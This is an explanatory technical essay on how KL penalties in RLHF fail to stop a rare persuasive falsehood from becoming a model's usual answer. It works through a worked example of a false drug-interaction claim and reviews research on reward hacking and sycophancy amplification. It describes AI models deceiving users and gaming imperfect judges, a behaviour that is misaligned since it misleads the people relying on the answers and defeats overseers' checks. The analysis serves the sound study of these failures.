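# How a small KL budget can buy consequential deception

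## What does a KL penalty measure, and what is it meant to prevent?

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Developers apply it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training in which a model that already writes fluent text learns to produce answers that people score highly. These scores are imperfect, so training for the score alone can produce bad answers that score well. The KL penalty is the most common safeguard against this, and Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, reports that most implementations use it as of 2026.

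Honesty is a hard case for a KL penalty because the earlier model may already give a certain false answer occasionally, and whoever does the scoring may rate that answer above the truth. Working out whether a limit on total change can stop the false answer from becoming the usual one takes both arithmetic and experiments, and both need a few exact terms.

### The training objective

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over answers. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as this distribution. The *reference* is a fixed model, usually a copy of the policy from the start of training. A *judge* gives each answer a score, called the *reward*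 and written r. The judge can be a person, another AI system, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here E[r] is the average reward of the policy's own answers, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence from the reference. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while at β = 0 the objective is just the average reward.

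In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) implement the objective by subtracting a penalty from each answer's reward. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference's. Because the answers are sampled from the policy, the average penalty is β times the KL divergence. Programs that work token by token usually give the reward once, at the end of the answer, and spread the penalty over the tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

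Ziegler's team found that two runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% a step, raising it when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. The targets were 6 units of divergence for vividly descriptive continuations of a story and 10 for cheerful ones, on continuations of at most 24 tokens. Such a target acts as a *KL budget*, a cap on total divergence. With a suitable β, the best policy under the penalty is also the best policy under the cap.

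### Measuring the divergence

The definition is a weighted average over all possible answers y:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) · ln [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, roughly 2.72, in probability.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference gives "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the policy gives each half the time. The policy gives "yes" 0.56 times as often as the reference, and the logarithm of 0.56 is −0.59. It gives "no" five times as often, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's answers, which is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61, or 0.51 nats. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.051, so the change improves the training objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

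Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the KL divergence in terms of someone who sees an answer from the policy and doesn't know which of the two models wrote it. The divergence is the evidence they can expect to gain in favour of the right one. In the example, 0.51 nats shifts even odds to about 5 to 3, which is weak evidence even though "no" has become five times as frequent.

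The order of the two names inside the brackets matters. The table keeps the same reference and changes the policy.

| Policy | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" 50%, "no" 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Always "yes" | 0.11 | infinite |
| Always "no" | 2.30 | infinite |
| "Maybe", which the reference never gives, 1% of the time; otherwise as the reference | infinite | 0.01 |

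RLHF uses the version in the middle column, which weights each answer by how often the policy gives it. An answer that the policy has stopped giving has weight zero and adds nothing to the sum. The KL rises only because the remaining answers are now more common than in the reference. If the policy drops an answer that the reference gives with probability q and keeps the others in proportion, the KL is −ln(1 − q) nats. The policy can therefore completely remove a warning that appears in half of the reference's answers with a KL of 0.69 nats. But if the policy adds an answer that the reference never gives, the KL is infinite, even if that answer appears only 1% of the time.

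Cohen and colleagues call this direction "safety-conscious" for that reason. An action that is very unlikely under the reference and fairly likely under the policy produces a high KL divergence, while a distance based on differences in probability could stay small. An infinite penalty is a limiting case, though, because a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. Every string therefore has a finite penalty, which discourages strings that are rare under the reference but doesn't rule them out.

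### What the penalty is for

Most visibly, the KL penalty keeps text readable. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without it, rewarding cheerful continuations of fiction passages as scored by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Given a passage that ended with "He had given her so much and she", the model produced a string of words that included "flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's score did not prevent such nonsense. In the experiments with human judges, the penalty was part of the task, because people rated only mood or vividness and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance.

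A KL penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward, because it preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy which only maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring string, or divides it among the strings that tie. Everyone who asked such a model for a story would get the same story, however good. The penalty discourages this because putting all the probability on one string out of a great many produces a large KL divergence from the original model.

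The KL penalty is also meant to guard against errors in the reward model. A reward model learns from comparisons between particular answers, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike those answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* they give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output close to what the reward model was trained on, and it deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists the purposes as stability, fluency and the mitigation of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through flaws in the scoring.

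None of these accounts includes honesty among the KL penalty's purposes. The closest purpose is protection against an imperfect reward model, which the penalty provides by keeping the policy close to the reference model. This guards against strange text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, but it does much less to prevent an ordinary-looking answer that the reference model sometimes gives and the reward model misjudges.

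The KL penalty has become less common where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, found that the penalty mostly hindered such training, because the model is supposed to move far from its starting point. In *Lecture 10* of the course for his textbook, Lambert says that the recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models omit the penalty. His own group measured the trade-off for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Lambert adds that checkable rewards are much less prone to this kind of exploitation than reward models are. But no program can check the answers to much of what people ask a model, and when a judge's opinion is the only score, preventing exploitation depends more on the penalty.

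### The hope, and some early trouble for it

The title of the paper by Cohen and colleagues states the hope behind the KL penalty as a rule of conduct. If the reference behaves acceptably, a policy close to it should too, and bad outcomes that are very unlikely under the reference should stay very unlikely. Likewise, a policy close to a mostly honest reference should be mostly honest.

Cohen and colleagues also question the KL penalty, because its reference is only a model that imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator must leave some probability on actions those people would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability.

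The early summarisation results of Ziegler and colleagues show that a reference may not be honest to begin with. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each of two datasets. The untuned reference model wrote 6 accurate summaries on each dataset. After training on human judgments, the scores rose to 26 and 29, largely because the policy copied whole sentences from the source, which usually stay true. The labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy, so the reward favoured accurate summaries, while the KL penalty favoured staying close to the less accurate reference. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* makes the general point that if the reference gives bad outputs some probability, the best policy under a KL penalty does too, and pushing that probability lower reduces the penalised reward.

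A more unsettling result came from a coding mistake in the same project, which flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training still favoured natural language but now sought the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the opening passage. Ziegler's team describe the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. They report no divergence for that run, so we can't tell from it how small a KL budget would have sufficed. It does show that a model trained to favour natural text can still produce very bad content.

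### Deception without intent

On the traditional definition, a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is disputed, and several authors have looked for a definition that requires neither. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adapts a definition from the biology of animal signals. On this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal, or its absence, and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X, but X is false. The paper suggests that, for an AI system, benefit can mean higher reward.

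For the KL question, that reading defines deception as producing false beliefs because doing so earns reward. This causal link separates deception from error, so a model that gets a date wrong and gains nothing by it has made a mistake. In *AI Deception*, a later survey with the same main title, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose three observable signs that a repeated error has become deception. The false signal becomes more likely as the benefit to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it demonstrably affects what the receiver believes and does. They compare the receiver's belief with the sender's, so their account depends on what the model believes. Kenton and colleagues compare the receiver's belief with the facts, which is an easier test to apply.

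Deception may mislead two different people. During training, the judge forms a false belief and rewards the answer. Later, a user believes the same kind of answer, which the model gives out of a habit learned in training, even though the user gives no reward. One way to test whether the false belief earned the reward is to tell the judge the truth and ask for a new score. If the score drops, the false belief was earning the reward. If it doesn't change, the judge was rewarding something else, such as a confident tone.

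Anyone who reserves the word "deception" for intentional acts can read "rewarded falsehood" instead without changing the argument about KL budgets, which uses only probabilities and rewards. Deception is *consequential* when the deceived person would have chosen differently had they known the truth.

### The example of the two drugs

A doctor prescribes a second drug to a person who already takes one, and the person asks a model whether it is safe to take both. The model writes 600 tokens, a little over a page, on what each drug does, when to take it and which side effects to watch for. One statement in the answer, the *crucial claim*, determines what the person will do. In some answers it is "safe to combine", which is false because the two drugs, invented for this example, are dangerous together.

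The reference model gives the false claim in 1% of its answers and a correct warning in the other 99%. The 1% is an assumption, but it is low compared with the error rate of a reference model that got 24 of 30 summaries wrong. The rest of the answer, including the dosing times, can be the same in both cases.

At 1% the false claim is an error, because reward has not affected how often the policy makes it. Suppose the judge knows no pharmacology and finds the reassuring answer more helpful than the warning. The false answer is then a *persuasive falsehood*, meaning that the judge scores it above the true answer. The difference between the two scores is the *reward gap*. If training makes the false claim more frequent because of that gap, the policy deceives in the sense defined above. The deception is consequential because the person relies on the claim and takes both drugs.

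The infinite penalty in the table gives no protection here, because the reference already makes the claim 1% of the time. The policy is penalized only for making it more often, and the penalty applies to the whole answer, even if averaging over 600 tokens makes it look tiny. How far the 1% rises depends on the reward gap relative to β, because the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

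## What is the best policy under a KL penalty?

The best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted copy of the reference. It multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to one:

tilt(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This reweighting is called an *exponential tilt*. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces it to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and by Csiszár in 1975. A few lines of algebra show that no other policy does as well.

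### Deriving the tilt

The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they fit into one sum:

Σ policy(y) · [ r(y) − β ln( policy(y) / reference(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) is the same number as β ln exp(r(y)/β). Writing it that way moves the reward inside the logarithm:

β Σ policy(y) · ln [ reference(y) exp(r(y)/β) / policy(y) ]

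The top of that fraction is not yet a probability distribution, because over all answers it adds up to Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's answers. Dividing it by Z gives the tilt. The factor of Z then comes out of the logarithm as a separate term:

objective = β ln Z − β · KL(policy ‖ tilt)

The policy has no effect on Z, so training can only change the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The tilt is therefore the only policy that maximises the objective, and the maximum is β ln Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof in this form. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from the tilt. Korbak and colleagues point out that this divergence is different from the one in the penalty, which measures distance from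 the reference.

In the two-drug example, the reference policy makes the false claim in 1% of its answers. Suppose β is 0.25 and the judge gives a reward of 1 to an answer with the false claim and 0 to an answer with the warning. The table compares five policies.

| Policy | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes the false claim | 0 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| The reference: false 1% of the time | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
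| The tilt: false 35.5% of the time | 0.355 | 0.248 | 0.107 |
| False half the time | 0.500 | 0.404 | 0.096 |
| Always makes the false claim | 1.000 | 1.151 | −0.151 |

The fully honest policy earns less reward than the reference policy and incurs a small penalty for moving away from it. The policy that always makes the false claim earns the most reward, but the penalty more than cancels it.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum using calculus, which explains why the share of false answers stops at 35.5%. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln(policy(y)/reference(y)) has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than the others, the policy could improve the objective by giving it more often, which would increase its penalty until the values were equal. Here the false answer has a reward of 1 and a penalty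 of 0.893, so its value is 0.107. The true answer has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.107, because it is rarer than in the reference, so its value is also 0.107.

As β shrinks towards zero, the tilt approaches a policy that gives only the highest-scoring answers the reference can produce. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty merely opposes this collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully.

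### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in light of evidence. The reference is the prior (the probabilities before the evidence), exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and the tilt is the posterior (the updated probabilities). On this view, training with a KL penalty approximates a posterior that is too large to compute directly.

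For exp(r/β) to be a probability, the reward must never be above zero. This condition is mild because subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z but not the tilt. In the two-drug example, subtracting 1 gives the false answer a reward of 0 and the true answer a reward of −1, so exp(r/β) is 1 for the false answer and 0.018 for the true one.

These factors can serve as the probabilities of keeping an answer. Suppose someone draws 10,000 answers from the reference, keeps every false one, and keeps each true one with probability of about 0.018. On average, they keep all 100 false answers and about 181 of the 9,900 true ones. False answers then make up 35.5% of what is left, the same share as in the tilt. The procedure raises this share by discarding most of the true answers, without adding any new falsehoods.

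The reward is evidence of the judge's approval. If the judge knows no pharmacology, that approval isn't reliable evidence of truth, and the update moves the policy towards the false claim. Korbak and colleagues say training can fail because the target distribution misrepresents what people want or because the training approximates the target badly. A persuasive falsehood is the first kind of failure. Better optimisation doesn't fix it, because even the policy that matches the target perfectly makes the false claim in over a third of its answers.

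### The odds of a false answer

A model can phrase the false claim and the warning in a great many ways, so it helps to sort all the answers to a prompt into a true group and a false group. Let M be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's answers in one group. Adding up the tilt over the false answers gives the reference's share of false answers times M for that group, divided by Z. The true group works the same way, and in the ratio of the two shares Z cancels:

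odds of false to true under the tilt = odds under the reference × M(false) / M(true)

When every answer in a group has the same reward, the multiplier is exp(reward gap/β). Z cancels, so there is no need to compute it. For real text, that would mean summing over every possible token sequence, which Wang and colleagues describe as infeasible.

In the two-drug example, the odds of the false claim start at 1 to 99. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, so the new odds are 55 to 99. Halving β squares the multiplier to nearly 3,000, which raises the false claim's share to about 97%. The KL divergence of such a shift, in nats, depends on both the starting share and the final one.

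Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the tilt for a real model and a real AI judge. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, trivia questions in which the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer and a background note gave the correct one. They allowed only these two answers, so they could read both probabilities from the model and apply the formula without any training. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. Averaged over 58 questions, the untilted model was wrong only 3.1% of the time.

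| β | Two-drug example, from 1% false | Trivia questions, from 3.1% wrong | Odds formula with a gap of 0.75, from 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 35.5% | 37.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.125 | 96.8% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

The last column applies the odds formula as if every question had the same starting share and a reward gap of 0.75, a value chosen here to fit the trivia results. It follows them closely, and some difference is expected because the questions vary. The researchers computed the tilt directly, so the experiment can't show whether training would reach it. It does show that a judge with ordinary scores between −1 and 1 can turn a rare error into the usual answer at a moderate β.

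Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same grouping to study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. (They and Dandapanthula's team write β for the inverse of the β used here, so these formulas and figures are conversions.) They express the change as a difference in shares:

change in the false share = share false × share true × [ M(false) − M(true) ] / Z

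The product of the reference's two shares is small when the reference almost always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira's team conclude that a confident reference effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only while the multiplier is modest. In the two-drug example, the reference is 99% confident and the product is 0.0099, yet a β of 0.25 raises the false share from 1% to 35.5%. The false share stays low after the tilt if the reference's false share is small compared with one divided by the multiplier. For example, if the reference made the false claim once in a million answers, the same tilt would produce a policy that made it about once in 18,000.

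### The falsehood keeps the reference's style

The tilt multiplies the ratio of any two answers' probabilities by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards, so answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio. Suppose the reference phrases the false claim in three ways, which appear in 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1% of its answers. If the judge scores all three alike, the tilt at a β of 0.25 multiplies each by 35.5, giving about 21%, 11% and 4%. The first phrasing is still twice as common as the second. The warnings all become rarer by the same factor, so they keep their proportions too.

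The tilted policy therefore gives false answers more often than the reference does, but draws them from the same distribution. They have the same vocabulary and the same fluent explanation of dosing times. Korbak and colleagues cite this inherited fluency as one reason KL penalties work so well. It is a drawback when the answer is a persuasive falsehood, because a reader looking for garbled or unnatural text would find nothing wrong.

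A judge rarely scores all phrasings alike. If a confident version of the false claim scores higher than a hesitant one, the confident version gains more probability relative to the reference. The policy still starts from the reference's style, so the rarer a phrasing is under the reference, the larger the reward advantage it needs to become common.

### The covariance theorem

The grouping into true and false answers is one case of a broader result. Shapira and colleagues consider any bounded measure g of an answer, such as its length or how strongly it agrees with the user. They prove that

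average of g under the tilt − average of g under the reference = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance, written Cov, is taken over the reference's answers and is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If g is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one, its average is the share of false answers. The tilt makes falsehoods more common exactly when the reference's false answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than its true ones. In principle, someone with samples from the reference and access to the judge could predict before any training whether falsehoods would become more or less common.

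The prediction is simplest when optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the differences in reward. In that case exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. For true and false answers this becomes

change in the false share ≈ share false × share true × (average reward of false answers − average reward of true answers) / β

So under weak optimisation, only the average rewards of the two groups matter. In the two-drug example, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 10, this approximation raises the false share from 1% to 1.099%, close to the exact 1.104%. At β = 0.25 it gives 5%, far below the true 35.5%.

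The size of that error follows from a lemma in the same paper. As 1/β increases, the share of false answers grows at a rate equal to the covariance of falsehood and reward under the *current* tilt. If the reward gap between false and true answers is constant, this rate is the gap times the current false share times the current true share. The rate is about 25 times higher when half the answers are false than when 1% are. The share of false answers can therefore look almost constant under weak optimisation, then rise steeply as β falls further.

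### When average rewards mislead

Under stronger optimisation, the change can even go in the opposite direction from what the average rewards suggest. The exponential gives most of its weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptional answers can outweigh the rest of their group. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which false answers have the higher average reward but a few true answers score extremely well. In that case, optimisation makes false answers more likely when it is weak but less likely when it is strong.

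The same arithmetic works against honesty when the groups are exchanged. Suppose the reference again gives false answers 1% of the time, and every true answer about the two drugs scores 1. Nine in ten of the false answers are clumsy and score 0, while the rest are very persuasive and score 3. False answers average 0.3, so a developer comparing averages would conclude that the judge favours honesty.

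| β | Multiplier on the odds of a false answer | False answers under the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 298 | 75% |

At a β of 2, the tilt makes false answers less common, as expected from the averages. At a β of 0.25, three-quarters of the answers are false, and nearly all of those are the persuasive kind, which made up 0.1% of the reference's answers.

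Checking the judge on typical answers will probably miss such a group. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a reference that gives bad outputs with a small probability ε, where the correct reward for a bad output is −1 but the judge gives it a positive reward γ. The judge's average error over the reference's answers is ε(1 + γ). If ε is 1% and γ is 1, the average error is 0.02, which looks like good calibration, but as β falls towards zero, the tilted policy puts nearly all its probability on the bad outputs.

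Their trivia experiment had the same difficulty. The researchers drew 256 answers from the untilted model and corrected the judge's score for each one. At a β of 0.25, this lowered the rate of wrong answers only from 37.7% to 33.5%, because about 97% of the draws were correct answers, which left the judge's scores for most of the wrong ones uncorrected.

### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n* sampling uses the judge without training the model. It draws n answers from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward, which also reweights the reference. Shapira and colleagues show that, when no two answers tie, each answer's weight is n · U^(n−1), where U is the fraction of the reference's answers that score no higher. The covariance theorem still holds with this weight in place of exp(r/β)/Z. It describes best-of-n sampling exactly, whereas training only approaches the exponential tilt.

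U depends only on an answer's rank, so the size of the reward gap doesn't matter. In the two-drug example, the false answer always scores higher, so best-of-n returns it whenever at least one of the n draws contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for 10 draws, 50% for 69 and 63% for 100. These probabilities stay the same even if the judge prefers the false claim only very slightly, whereas the tilt would then barely raise the false answer's probability unless β were also tiny.

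Researchers often compare best-of-n with trained policies by KL divergence from the reference, and for years they treated best-of-n's divergence as equal to ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound and that the actual divergence can be far lower. Its counterexample has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

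The bound is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one. Long texts usually meet this condition, but Beirami and colleagues also assume that every answer has a different reward. If the judge's score depends only on the crucial claim, and the program breaks ties at random, the choice is between two groups of answers. In the two-drug example, the divergence at n = 100 is then 2.3 nats, even though the texts are long. If the judge also scores style, best-of-n selects for style too, and the divergence moves closer to the bound.

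According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work proved that best-of-n approaches the tilt in the limit under simplifying assumptions, but later work showed that it need not be close to the tilt for finite n. They also describe *soft best-of-n*, which chooses among the n answers at random with weights proportional to exp(r/β). The divergence of the tilt from this method's distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, so it is a practical way to sample approximately from the tilt when computing Z is infeasible.

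### What the tilt cannot do

The tilt multiplies the reference's probabilities, so it can't create an answer that has zero probability under the reference, or remove one that has a positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the second property as a guarantee against collapse onto a few answers. This guarantee does little for the user, since at a β of 0.125 only 3% of answers give the correct warning about the two drugs.

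A target that removes falsehoods altogether would set their probability to zero and rescale the other probabilities. Korbak and colleagues describe a target of this kind for a dialogue system that must never swear. For the two drugs, such a target would stay very close to the reference, since the fully honest policy has a penalty of only 0.003. But setting this target requires a judge who can tell which answers are false, and the persuasive falsehood arises because the judge can't.

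### How trained policies differ from the tilt

The derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A real model uses the same network weights for every prompt, has limited capacity and is trained for a finite number of steps. Shapira and colleagues and Dandapanthula's team acknowledge that the exact tilt is an idealisation. These differences can make a falsehood rarer or more common than the formula predicts.

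Rare answers may gain less than the tilt implies, because a policy learns from the answers it samples. If the false claim about the two drugs starts at 1% and training samples eight answers to the question, the chance that any of them contains the claim is under 8%. The claim could therefore stay rare for longer. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) finds a related effect in reasoning models trained with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, where updates for common reasoning steps dominate those for rare ones. But because the same weights are used for every prompt, the model could carry over a habit of reassurance from prompts where false comfort was more common at the start.

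Some algorithms also lead to policies other than the exponential tilt. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO settles on combine the reward and the reference by a different rule. For such algorithms, the odds formula is only a rough guide.

When a model uses tools, the text of a session may include search results, which the model does not write. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a tilt over the whole session can reweight these results along with the model's own words. For example, the tilt might make a reassuring search result more likely, which no policy can do, so the optimum may be unattainable.

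The KL penalty in the code may be weaker than the one in the objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that nearly every implementation of GRPO has this problem. The usual formula estimates the KL divergence correctly on average, but differentiating it gives a biased gradient, so the penalty barely restrains the policy even at a reasonable β. The guide recommends subtracting the penalty from the reward instead, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Without that correction, a policy can end up further from the reference than the tilted policy for its stated β, and a persuasive falsehood can become more common than the odds formula predicts.

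## How many nats does it take to make a rare falsehood common?

If the reference makes the false claim about the two drugs in 1% of its answers, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 1.61 nats to make it in half of its own. Reaching 90% takes 3.82 nats. A formula gives both figures from p, the reference's share of false answers, and q, the policy's share.

least KL = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

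This is the divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability q and the other with probability p. Each coin has a Bernoulli distribution, meaning it has only two outcomes, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives the formula for such distributions. The formula applies to language models because each answer either contains the false claim or doesn't.

### Why no policy can do it with less

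The policy's probability for one particular false answer is q times that answer's share of all the policy's false answers. The reference's probability for it is p times the corresponding share. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into ln(q/p), which is the same for every false answer, and a second part that depends on the wording. True answers split in the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over the policy's answers gives

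KL(policy ‖ reference) = least KL + q · D(false) + (1 − q) · D(true)

D(false) is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference when we look only at their false answers, and D(true) is the same for true answers. Neither can be negative, so the total KL is at least the value the two-outcome formula gives, however the policy words its answers.

The result is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that merging outcomes, or processing them in any other way, never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) derives the same bound by replacing every outcome with a yes-or-no label for whether the event happened.

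The exponential tilt reaches this minimum when all the false answers share one reward and all the true answers share another. It then keeps the reference's proportions within each group, so D(false) and D(true) are both zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the case where a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. The tilt has the lowest divergence of any policy with the same average reward, and a policy with a higher average reward must have a higher divergence.

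A policy that favours one wording needs more nats. Suppose it makes the false claim half the time, but always in a wording that makes up a tenth of the reference's false answers. D(false) is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The total rises by half of that, from 1.61 to 2.77 nats.

Without the grouping, the required divergence would look far larger. If the reference gave each of the 600 tokens in an answer a probability of one half, a policy that always produced that exact answer would have a divergence of 416 nats. A policy that always makes the false claim, but draws its wording from the reference's false answers, has a divergence of only 4.61 nats.

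### The cost at different levels of rarity

The table gives the least divergence, in nats, for several starting and final shares.

| Reference makes the false claim | Policy: 10% | Policy: 50% | Policy: 90% | Policy: always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 1 time in a million | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 | 13.82 |
| 1 time in a billion | 1.75 | 9.67 | 18.33 | 20.72 |

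The last column is ln(1/p), because the second half of the formula is zero at q = 1. *Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) states the general rule that conditioning a distribution on an event produces a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of the event's probability. Conditioning here means keeping only the reference's false answers.

These amounts are within the range that developers have allowed. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats. A policy that used all 6 nats on one false claim could raise the chance of making it from one in a thousand to over 90%. With 10 nats, it could raise that chance from one in a million to about 76%. In their experiments, the budget also had to cover changes in mood or vividness.

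### Why rarity adds so little

A claim in the bottom row of the table is ten million times rarer than one in the top row, but making it half of all answers takes only six times as many nats. For small p the formula is close to

least KL ≈ q · ln(1/p) − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the policy's choice between false and true, about 0.69 nats at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. Rarity enters only through the logarithm. Each time the claim becomes ten times rarer, the divergence rises by 2.30 × q nats, which is 1.15 nats for a final share of 50%.

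Twenty heads in a row from a fair coin have a probability of about one in a million. Replacing one fair toss with a certain head produces a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so replacing all twenty produces 13.9 nats. Thirty heads in a row are about a thousand times less likely than twenty, yet the ten extra tosses add only 6.9 nats. Because probabilities multiply from toss to toss, their logarithms add, and the same is true of the tokens in an answer.

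### What a fixed budget allows

Solving the formula for q at a fixed divergence gives the largest share of false answers that any policy can reach within that budget.

| Reference makes the false claim | Budget: 0.1 nats | Budget: 1 nat | Budget: 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 8% | 36% | 77% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 53% |
| 1 time in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 1 time in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 17% |

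One nat can make a claim that appears in one in a hundred of the reference's answers 36 times as common, and one that appears in one in a million 95,000 times as common. The rarer claim is still less common than the other, but by a factor of about four instead of 10,000.

A policy that always makes the one-in-a-million claim has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference. Suppose a policy instead makes the claim deliberately on one occasion in 13.8, or 7.2% of the time, and otherwise answers as the reference does. Its divergence is at most one nat, because a mixture of two policies never has a higher KL divergence than the weighted average of their divergences, which here are 13.8 and zero. The mixture's actual divergence is below one nat, so the best policy within a one-nat budget can make the claim more often, 9.5% of the time.

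*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves in general how the largest possible probability of an action depends on p, the probability that the reference takes it. Under a fixed KL budget, this maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(1/p) as p falls. Under a fixed limit on chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure, it shrinks faster, in proportion to the square root of p.

The subject of a false claim doesn't affect how many nats it takes to make the claim common. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) studies classifiers whose data may shift by a limited divergence after training, and builds on an earlier result that the worst-case probability of an event under such a limit depends only on its original probability. If the reference produces a dangerous claim about two drugs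 as often as a harmless spelling habit, it therefore takes the same number of nats to make either one equally common. Only the judge's scores can make one less attractive than the other.

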